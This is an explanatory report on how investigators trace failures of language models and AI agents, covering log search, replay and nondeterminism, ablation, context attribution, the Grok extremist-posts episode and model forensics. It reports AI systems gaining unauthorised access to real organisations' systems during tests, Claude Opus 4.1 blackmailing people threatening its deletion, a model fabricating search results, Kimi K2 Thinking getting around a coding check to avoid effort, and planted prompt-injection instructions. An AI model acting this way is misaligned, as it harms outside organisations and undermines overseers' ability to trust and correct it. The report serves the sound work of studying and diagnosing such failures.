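The talk also describes a mistake Claude kept making. While a model writes an answer, the servers cache intermediate results for the text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they must reprocess many prompts, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside. Palcuie's graphs show requests roughly doubling at the moment the errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers, but the cache needed repair. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions now covers this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause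 in others.

Palcuie called models "superhuman" at gathering signals from logs, but did not trust them to interpret those signals. These are one engineer's stories, and models have improved since March. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported similar trouble in August. One AI agent reading transcripts for the investigation missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

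### Searching the text

Investigators can sort requests by version or region, because the database stores these as fields. Often, though, a failure is visible only in what the model wrote, so they have to search the text.

The simplest method is to search for exact words. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it depends on guessing the wording. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals, but models refused in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words. Exact search works better for program output, such as the error message "command not found".

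A search by similarity of meaning can find relevant texts even when their wording differs. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and ranks the texts by how close they are to an example. Someone then has to decide how far down the ranking to read. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) used this method to find conversations about particular work activities and examined only the 300 closest matches for each. It repeated the search for some activities to a depth of 1,000 and then 10,000 to estimate how many relevant conversations lay further down. The method is also weak at finding omissions. For example, "You can withdraw at any time" is a good answer for one account and a harmful one for another, but the software gives both copies the same numbers.

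A language model can read and judge each transcript. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using this method to look for cheating in tests of AI agents. Three reviewer models received the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of types of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5.

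The message numbers let a person check the claim quickly. This matters because models sometimes claim to have found things that are not in the transcript, as Dubois and colleagues report. Models also overlook things in long transcripts, and some start doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side and having people read the cases where the methods disagree.

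How much a model catches depends heavily on what it is asked to find. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner matched a researcher's labels almost perfectly on whether an agent had refused. But *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judging production conversations with transaction agents caught only about 18% to 22% of defect patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of the defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is 50%. If it flags nothing, the true rate can't be calculated this way and could be almost anything.

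False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare, because they can be as numerous as the real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of items. In a million items, there are 1,000 real cases, and a reader that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest adds 999 false ones. People then have to sort the flags, and they also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

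### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Finding a few bad cases among many test runs is the same problem as finding them in production. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest dating from April.

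The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which took place in January, three months before the earliest case known until then. The July review had relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides for itself what to look up and read, because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. The search missed the set of transcripts containing this incident, which came from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. The wording of the post suggests that these transcripts were never among the 141,006,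 in which case reading those more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from other kinds of tests. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

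Finding the four again is only weak evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches 70% of incidents would catch all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan. Claude also read only what the first scan had flagged, so it could not find an incident whose transcript contained none of the signs that scan looked for.

### Estimating what a search missed

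Investigators can estimate how many failures a search missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Suppose a model scans 100,000 transcripts and flags 400, and people confirm that 50 are real failures. They then read 3,000 of the 99,600 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no failures.

That doesn't mean there are none left. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts are failures, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is about

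(1 − p)^3000

The chance of finding no failures in the sample falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, up to about 0.1% of the 99,600 transcripts, or about 100, may be failures. The search found 50, so it may have caught only a third of the total. Dividing 3 by the size of a sample with no failures gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate.

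The hundred is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. To tighten the limit enough to show that the search caught at least 90% of the failures, people would have to read about 39,000 of the unflagged transcripts without finding a failure. Most investigations will have to accept a looser limit and publish it along with the count.

The people who read the sample should not rely on the model that did the search, because it would probably overlook the same failures again. A second search by a different method can estimate the total number of failures with less work. Suppose the first search finds 50 failures and the second finds 40, including 20 of the first 50. The second search has then found 40% of the failures known from the first. If it also found about 40% of all failures, the total is about 100. This assumes that a failure missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by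 the other. Two language models may well find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low.

An estimate from a random sample covers only the transcripts in the pool that was sampled. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) found that random samples of websites from Tranco, a list of popular sites, underestimated how common security problems were in the broader Common Crawl collection by about 30%, even when the samples were large. Before sampling, investigators therefore need to check the pool for missing transcripts by comparing it with a separate record, such as the count of runs kept by the machines that ran them.

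## How do investigators show that a particular input caused the failure?

Suppose the advice firm has stopped cutting its answers short, then receives a new kind of complaint. The assistant now tells some clients with fixed-term accounts that they can withdraw early for free, and this time the mistake is in the model's raw output. The failed requests share one retrieved passage, an old promotional page that reads "Withdraw at any time, free of charge".

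The page is a plausible cause of the bad answers, but the search may pick it for every question about withdrawals, including the many that the assistant answers correctly. The firm has to run a failed request again, with the page and without it, to find out whether the page is the cause.

### Replaying a request

The firm can start a replay at two points. It can send the stored context straight to the model, which tests only the model and the serving software. Or it can run the client's question through the whole system, so that the harness searches the store and calls the tools again. If the stored context still produces the bad answer but the whole system doesn't, a document, a tool or the harness has probably changed since the failure.

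An agent that moved money in the original run could move it again in a replay, so the firm has to give the agent the recorded results instead of running the tools. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it asks for a different account, for example, there is no recorded result to return.

The model may give a different answer even when investigators rerun it on the stored context. Its maker may have updated it without telling the firm. Reusing the recorded seed repeats the random choice of tokens (words or pieces of words), but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control small differences in the arithmetic behind the tokens' probabilities.

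### Eighty answers to one question

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

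The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. But an AI chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab used this test to show that the differences don't mainly come from the chip's many parts finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation.

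The size of a batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies with how many other people are using the service. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches because that is faster. This usually has a tiny effect on the probabilities, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. A firm could therefore record the context, the seed and every setting and still fail to reproduce an answer because it didn't log how busy the server was.

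The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the servers ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. The company then reduced the time to 42 seconds.

Other engineers have since reduced this overhead. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, brought it down to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). On a live service, though, a single request that needs such a mode still forces the whole batch through the slower routines, which cut the batch's output per second by 56% in one test (*LLM-42*, 2026). *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work so that the model always receives it in a repeatable shape. In November 2026,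 Xin, Feng and colleagues reported in *Detent* that they served models reproducibly at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes.

Answers can vary even when each request runs alone, without batching. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a server that reuses cached results for the beginning of a prompt groups the arithmetic differently, which can change the answer. The paper also cites an experiment in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, so a firm that replays requests on its own test servers may be measuring a noticeably different system.

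A reproducible mode is most useful to an investigation if production was already running in it when the failure happened. If the firm switches it on afterwards, every replay will give the same answer, which may well be a good one. Suppose "New York City" had been the failure in the Feynman test. A single replay would have missed it more than 99% of the time, and an investigator would have needed about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If production wasn't reproducible, it makes more sense to replay the request many times with the mode off and measure how often it fails.

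### Removing the suspect passage

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, define a cause in the usual way, as a preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred. They argue that only an experiment can therefore prove a cause, by removing the suspected event and checking whether the failure disappears. Removing one part of the input or system for this purpose is called *ablation*. Cleve and Zeller were working on ordinary programs, where a given input either crashes the program or doesn't. With a language model, investigators have to compare the failure rate with the suspected part present to the rate with it removed.

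The firm sends the stored context to the model 200 times unchanged and 200 times without the promotional page. It keeps the model version, the temperature and the rest of the context the same. It alternates between the two contexts so a busy hour or an unannounced model update affects both equally. The person who marks the answers doesn't know which context produced them.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
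|---|---|---|
| With the page | 14 | 186 |
| Without the page | 0 | 200 |

*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split this uneven if the page made no difference. In that case, the 14 wrong answers would have landed among the 400 runs at random. The first would have had a 200 in 400 chance of landing in the group with the page, the second 199 in 399, and so on. The chance that all 14 landed there is

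(200/400) × (199/399) × … × (187/387) ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. The usual two-sided version of the test also counts the opposite result, with all 14 in the group without the page, and gives about 1 in 10,000. If the firm had tried 50 different passages before finding this one, it should multiply that figure by 50 to allow for the extra chances of a fluke. The result, 0.5%, would still be strong evidence.

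The number of replays matters because the failure is intermittent. With the page in place, the request fails 7% of the time, so ten runs would show no failures about 48% of the time. Ten clean runs after removing the page would therefore be weak evidence that the page caused the failure. If the firm had stopped at 50 runs of each version, with four failures with the page and none without it, the probability of a difference at least that large in the same direction would have been about 6% even if the page had no effect. Most statisticians would call that inconclusive.

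The failure rate without the page could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of runs. If the assistant answers this question 10,000 times a month, up to 150 of those clients could still get the wrong answer after the firm deletes the page.

Deleting a passage also shortens the context and moves everything after it, and either change could affect the answer. To test for this, investigators can do a third set of 200 runs with the page replaced by an unrelated passage of the same length. If the failures disappear in those runs too, the page's content caused them.

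### When two passages are involved

The test shows that the page was necessary for most of the failures, but not that it was enough to cause them. Suppose the context also contains a note for staff saying that promotional terms override the fee schedule. The model may give the wrong answer only when it sees both. The firm can find this out by testing all four combinations:

| Failure rate | Staff note present | Staff note removed |
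|---|---|---|
| Promotional page present | 7% | 0% |
| Promotional page removed | 0% | 0% |

If the firm had tested only the page, it would have deleted it and left the note to distort the next promotion.

The opposite error is worse, because the test can miss a passage that caused the failure. If the retrieval store holds two copies of the promotional page and the search retrieves both, either copy can still cause the failure when the other is removed. The failure rate hardly changes, so a firm that removes one passage at a time would conclude that neither copy matters.

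The result also may not apply to other requests. All 400 runs used one client's question, so the firm should repeat the comparison on several of the other failed requests. The page triggered the failure, but the underlying flaw might be that nobody removes expired promotions from the store, or that the model gives more weight to a confident advertisement than to a dry fee schedule.

### Searching a long context by halves

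The firm was lucky to have an obvious suspect. If it had 64 passages and no idea which one was responsible, removing them one at a time would take almost 2,700 replays. With a 7% failure rate, it would need 42 replays per passage removed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure if the cause is still there.

*Delta debugging*, the method that Cleve and Zeller describe, removes large pieces first:

1. Split the context into two halves and test each alone. If one still produces the failure, discard the other half and start again.
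2. If neither does, split the context into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the context with each piece removed. Discard whatever the failure does not need.
3. Keep making the pieces smaller until they are single passages and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

If a single passage caused the failure, six rounds of halving are enough to find it among 64. With two tests per round and 42 replays per test, that takes about 500 replays. A test that misses the failure by chance can slow the search or stop it early, but it won't make the firm discard the passage that caused the failure, because the firm discards text only after the failure has occurred without that text. If something else in the context can cause the same failure, however, the firm could discard the passage by mistake.

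In Cleve and Zeller's example, printing a certain web page crashed an early version of the Mozilla browser. Their program reduced the page from 896 lines to one in 57 runs. With *n* pieces, the method takes about log₂ *n* tests in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst. Grouping related pieces helps. When they searched 8,721 changes to another program for the one that broke it, grouping the changes by function cut the number of tests from 470 to 97.

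Delta debugging also works on prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples that developers put in prompts. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out why models refuse harmless requests. In one case, the search reduced the programming question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill", and the model answered when that word was replaced with "terminate". The program removes whole sentences before single words, to keep the text readable for as long as possible, and a second model judges whether each reply is a refusal. Across six models and two sets of prompts, it needed about 14 calls per prompt.

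Zhou and colleagues warn that the fragment they find may not be the root cause. A prompt may contain several fragments that would each trigger a refusal, and the search stops at one. A shortened prompt may also fail for a different reason from the original. Their results suggest that these problems matter in practice. Rewording only the fragment stopped the refusals for 86% of the prompts in one set, which averaged about eight words, but for only 52% in the other, which averaged 18 words. An assembled context can run to thousands of words, so as a final test the firm should remove the passage from the full context and check that the failure stops.

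### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Investigators need many replays partly because each one gives only a yes-or-no result. If the firm can read the model's probabilities, it can instead give the model a version of the context followed by the original bad answer, and calculate how likely the model was to write that answer. This takes one pass through the model and involves no random choice.

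Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, build on this idea. Their program makes many copies of the context, each with a random selection of sentences removed, and records the probability *p* of the original answer for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, an estimate of how much its presence raised the probability of the answer. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The program therefore needs fewer runs than there are sentences. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

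Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between a source that supports a statement and a source that caused the model to make it. An investigator needs to find the source that caused it. If the model misread the fee schedule, nothing in the context supports the wrong answer, but a removal test can still identify the sentence it misread.

The formula adds up the separate effects of passages, so it fits badly when two passages matter only together or when either one is enough. It also measures the probability of only one exact wording. If removing a passage made "You can withdraw at any time" less likely but "Withdraw whenever you like" more likely, the passage would score high even though clients were still getting the same bad advice.

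### Methods for very long contexts

ContextCite becomes slow and less accurate when the context runs to tens of thousands of words. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) combines scoring with repeated halving. For 200 passages, the program might start with eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each of those in half. It then scores the new groups and repeats the process until five single passages remain.

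TracLLM scores a group in three ways and takes the highest score, after doubling the second to put it on a similar scale:

- **Alone:** how likely the answer is when the group is the only context.
- **Removed:** how far the probability drops when the group is missing from the full context.
- **Added in random order:** how much the probability rises when the group joins others that are already there. This is an estimate of the *Shapley value*, a way of dividing credit between the members of a team.

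The third score accounts for passages that work together. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone leads to the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. Whichever passage the program adds second completes the argument and gets a high score. Because each passage gets that high score only when it is added after the other, TracLLM averages only the top 20% of a passage's scores.

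*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group at Pennsylvania State University, avoids most of the removals by using attention weights. The model already computes these numbers, which indicate how much each earlier token influences a later one. A plain average of the weights works poorly because attention tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead to the same answer. AttnTrace therefore scores 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so that those passages appear together less often.

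The AttnTrace paper compares these methods on documents of about 11,000 words into which the researchers had inserted the same malicious instruction five times. Each method had to name five passages of 100 words:

| Method | Named passages that contained the instruction | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 seconds |
| Each passage removed | 17% | 192 seconds |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 seconds |
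| TracLLM | 94% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 seconds |

Removing one passage at a time does badly because the other four copies of the instruction remain. Testing each passage alone takes the least computation and does as well as TracLLM here, but only because each copy works by itself. Another test in the TracLLM paper used two inserted texts that misled the model only in combination. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the inserted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in the same kind of test.

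Both programs always name a fixed number of passages, usually five, even when only one or two are responsible. They can miss some when more than five are responsible. The TracLLM paper suggests removing the five, checking whether the answer changes, and searching again if it doesn't. With ten malicious instructions in the context, this took about two rounds on average.

Firms that rent a closed model also can't run AttnTrace on it directly, because they can't see its attention weights. AttnTrace used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. In its tests, removing the passages identified using Llama cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. But attackers write their instructions to override almost any model, so it isn't surprising that Llama and GPT-5 react to the same text. Failures that come from a peculiarity of one model are harder to trace this way. *AttriBoT*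 (2024), which also uses smaller stand-in models to speed up attribution, found that they make the scores less faithful to the original model.

Sometimes no passage in the context is responsible, because the model learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends ContextCite and TracLLM to divide responsibility for an answer between the context and the model's weights. Asking the model which passages it used is quick but unreliable. In one of the TracLLM tests, 88% of the passages that GPT-4o cited were false documents that the researchers had planted, and these were the correct passages to cite. The share fell to 50% when each document included the sentence "Do not cite this passage."

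Most of the published evidence comes from planted texts like these, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a method. Finding real planted instructions and tracing a mistake through an agent's many steps bring further problems because, as *Tokengeist* (2026) notes, these methods treat the context as one flat text and explain a single answer. The advice firm can best use them to produce a shortlist of passages, which it can then test by ablation on the model that failed.

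### Which instructions made Grok post extremist comments

In July 2025, xAI published the results of a line-by-line ablation of a system prompt, a technique Anthropic has also used on its programming agent Claude Code. Grok's account on X had posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, two months after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had accidentally added outdated instructions to those Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours.

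xAI reported that it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the language responsible. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the result on his blog. xAI named three "operative lines":

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

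According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases in order to be engaging, and to reinforce the views of the users it was replying to, including hate speech in the same thread. This explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that has to match the tone of a post will probably write something hateful in reply to a hateful post. The second line looks harmless if one doesn't consider that case.

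xAI's statement is much less detailed than CrowdStrike's report on its crash. xAI didn't report failure rates, the number of replays, or whether each line could cause the problem alone or it took all three. Its account also implies that the lines did the most harm when combined with extremist posts by users, so the result of the ablation would depend heavily on which threads xAI replayed.

xAI also described the update as "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xai apologizes for groks extremist antisemitic posts*. That may be true of the trigger, since the company had changed the code around the model and not the model itself. But removing lines from a prompt while keeping the same model can't show that the model played no part. To test that, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and threads to other models.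 If they had stayed civil, Grok's training would have been part of the cause.

Czopek (2025) pointed to a different instruction two days after the posts appeared, before xAI had explained them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. The public line is not among the three that xAI later named. It may have been harmless, or it may have worsened the effect of the outdated instructions. xAI could have found out by replaying the threads with the public line alone, the outdated lines alone, both and neither, but it published no such comparison.

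## How is the decisive step found in a long agent run?

Each of Grok's extremist posts was a single reply, so xAI could examine one context at a time. In a long agent run, every call to the model adds text that later calls rely on. A mistake at step 12 may do no visible harm until step 300. Most of the steps in between will look reasonable, because the agent is responding sensibly to something untrue.

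### A withdrawal from the wrong account

Suppose a client asks the advice firm's agent to move 5,000 euros to her current account by Friday, from wherever it costs her least. The run has eight steps:

1. The agent lists her savings accounts. Account 1182 has a fixed term, and account 1190 allows free withdrawals.
2. It requests the details of both. The tool returns those of 1182, but for 1190 it replies "Account unavailable. Retry after 60 seconds."
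3. The agent writes in its working notes that 1190 is closed.
4. It looks up the penalty for an early withdrawal from 1182, which is 2%.
5. It looks up the cost of a short loan, which is 3%.
6. It chooses 1182.
7. It withdraws the money, and the client pays a penalty of 100 euros.
8. It tells her that it used the cheapest source.

An investigator who started reading at the withdrawal would see that the agent had compared two costs and picked the lower one. Every step from step 4 onwards is reasonable given the false note.

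The *decisive step* is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is step 3. "Earliest" matters because the agent could also have avoided the penalty later, for example by asking the client before withdrawing the money.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, give a formula for a faulty step, based on a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for diagnosing failed runs. They write a run as a series of actions *a* and resulting states *s*:

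σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ)

Let f(σ) be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with action *i* corrected. Step *i* is at fault if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

Several steps can meet this condition, and the decisive step is the one with the lowest *i*. Wang and colleagues consider the definition too narrow. A badly written prompt can spoil a run before the first step, and a run that finishes normally can still give a wrong answer.

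The formula also treats the outcome of a corrected run as fixed. But the model makes new choices after the correction, so the outcome can vary between reruns, and investigators again have to compare failure rates.

### Restarting the run at different points

The firm can look for the decisive step by restarting the run from saved copies of its state. Suppose the client pays a penalty in 6 of 50 runs restarted from just before step 3, and in 46 of 50 restarted from just after it. The jump from 12% to 92% suggests that step 3 was the decisive one. As a check, the firm changes the note to "1190 temporarily unavailable" and restarts the run another 50 times, and the client pays a penalty in only 3 of them.

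The 12% also estimates how often the agent makes this mistake when it gets that reply from the tool, which helps estimate how many other clients may have paid a needless penalty.

Testing every step of a long run this way would take too many restarts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post on the AI Alignment Forum about investigating harmful actions by models, suggests a binary search instead. A run of 1,000 steps then needs only about ten starting points. At 50 restarts each, that is 500 restarts instead of 50,000. The search relies on the failure rate jumping once. If the agent drifts towards failure over a hundred steps, the search will still return a single step, and the firm will probably fix the wrong thing.

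Restarting the run from a step requires the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at that step. If the agent then makes a tool call that wasn't in the original run, such as asking about account 1190 again, the post suggests a language model could invent the tool's reply. A reply that a real bank would never send could change what the agent does next, so people should read some of the invented replies before trusting the rates.

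### Naming the agent and naming the step

A method that needs fewer resources is to have a language model read the transcript and identify what caused the failure. When several agents share a task, the model can try to identify the agent responsible, the step, or both. Identifying the agent is easier, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In a run of 60 steps shared equally by three agents, a random guess has a one in three chance of picking the right agent and a one in 60 chance of picking the right step. Identifying the right step also identifies the right agent, so a model's score for steps can't be higher than its score for agents.

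The two tasks also need different evidence. If a false figure appears throughout the transcript, the reader can usually see which agent introduced it. To name the decisive step, the reader has to judge what would have happened if that agent had acted differently at each earlier point, but the transcript records only what did happen. Careful readers may disagree about whether the error lies in the step where the agent misread a document or in the next one, where it wrote the figure down. The agent's name may be enough for a team that only has to decide which agent's instructions to rewrite, but it doesn't help when there is only one agent, as at the advice firm.

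### From the step to its cause

Step 3 could have gone wrong for several reasons. The three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues propose are useful here as a list of hypotheses, each with its own evidence. They divide system factors into training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, and contextual factors into the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. Applied to the withdrawal, the list looks like this:

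| Kind of cause | What might have happened | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness cut off "Retry after 60 seconds" | Harness logs and recent changes to its code |
| Context | The account service was limiting requests | The tool's error codes and documentation |
| Observation | The agent overlooked the second sentence | The context as sent, and the reasoning text |
| Understanding | The agent took "unavailable" to mean "closed" | The reasoning text and the working notes |
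| Decision | The agent knew it could retry but chose not to | The reasoning text and the tools it could use |
| Execution | The agent meant to retry but sent a faulty request | The tool call, compared with the stated plan |

The assembled context rules out part of the table. If the second sentence never reached the model, the harness is at fault and the agent did not overlook anything. If the sentence is there, the investigator has to read the *reasoning text*, the working that many models write out before they act, often called the "chain of thought". Ezell and colleagues list reasoning text, the model's actions, and basic log data such as times and identifiers among the few kinds of evidence relevant to all three groups of causes.

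More than one row can apply to the same failure. Here, the service was limiting requests and the agent misread its reply, so the firm could reduce the number of requests, reword the error message or add an instruction to retry. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" describes a visible flaw in an agent's behavior, and that the term does not assume a human-like mind.

### What the OpenClaw assistant leaves behind

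All of this works only if someone kept the notes, the tool replies and the reasoning text. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves on disk. Users install it on their own machines and send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files and send emails.

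They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and copied the whole disk after each. By comparing each copy with the one before, they could see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's own activity and checked the remaining files against what they had asked the assistant to do. They sorted the traces into five groups:

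- reasoning, including the reasoning text and the name of the model that produced it
- identity and configuration, such as settings, permissions and the files that describe the assistant's persona
- knowledge, such as daily memory files and a profile of the user
- communication, including messages, attachments and the channels they came through
- actions, including tool calls, their results and scheduled tasks

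The richest source is the session transcript, which has entries of several of these kinds and links each tool call to its result by an identifier. It survives an ordinary deletion because OpenClaw only renames the file. OpenClaw also keeps separate running logs, but it deletes those older than 24 hours. These logs are worth saving quickly, because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript may mean someone edited the transcript.

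Investigators can also misread the transcript. OpenClaw's main agent can hand work to subagents, and in a subagent's transcript the messages labelled "user" may come from the main agent. An investigator who didn't know this could blame a person for the main agent's instruction. With some models, the transcript also includes reasoning and tool results that the user never saw.

Gruber and Hilgert could not recover the exact context the model had received at each step, because OpenClaw doesn't store it and the memory files that went into it may have changed since. When the agent itself read or edited such a file, the transcript can help rebuild an earlier version, but it doesn't show changes the user made directly. OpenClaw also doesn't explicitly log which tools were available. The reasoning text is often incomplete too, because the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return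 only a summary.

Repeating an action did not always produce the same traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of things to check periodically. The absence of a scheduled task therefore does not prove that the user never asked for a reminder. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version on one operating system and did not examine the machine's memory or network traffic, which might have held some of the missing information. But an investigator who has only the disk would have to guess part of the context to restart an OpenClaw run from the middle.

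### Mistake or misalignment?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it to explain why the reason for an action matters. If the agent was trying to make the program faster and didn't realise what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need much stronger measures.

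The post calls the work of telling these cases apart *model forensics*. It calls a bad action a *mistake* if the AI system caused harm without realising it, and *misalignment* if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. It lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had treated the material as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

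The list is good evidence that a bad action doesn't prove a bad motive, but some of its explanations are not very reassuring. One is that Claude Mythos Preview acted aggressively because of an excessive drive to complete the user's task. Anthropic describes reckless actions by the same model as a form of misalignment. The blackmail in 18% of runs also still needs an explanation.

In *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, researchers read the model's reasoning text to form hypotheses about why it acted, then change the instructions or the environment to test them. They tried this in six environments where models behave in worrying ways. Since nobody knows the true motive, they judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

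The post sketches one of these investigations. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for a certain kind of coding error to a software library, and then to save a small file to the project. The library was already full of such errors, so the new check blocked the file. The model was supposed to fix the errors first, but in 13% of runs it found a way around the check. Its reasoning text contained remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. The researchers tested three predictions:

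1. If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
2. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked about the task as an outsider. It never did.
3. If it knew that the user would object, it should try to hide what it had done. Given a choice between a narrow review that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would find it, it should pick the narrow one more often after cheating. It didn't.

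The researchers concluded that the model really was avoiding effort but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are rightly cautious about the third result, since the model may have recognised the choice as a test or failed to understand it. The test is also narrower than their definition. People often cut corners knowing that the boss would object, without trying to hide it, and a model might do the same.

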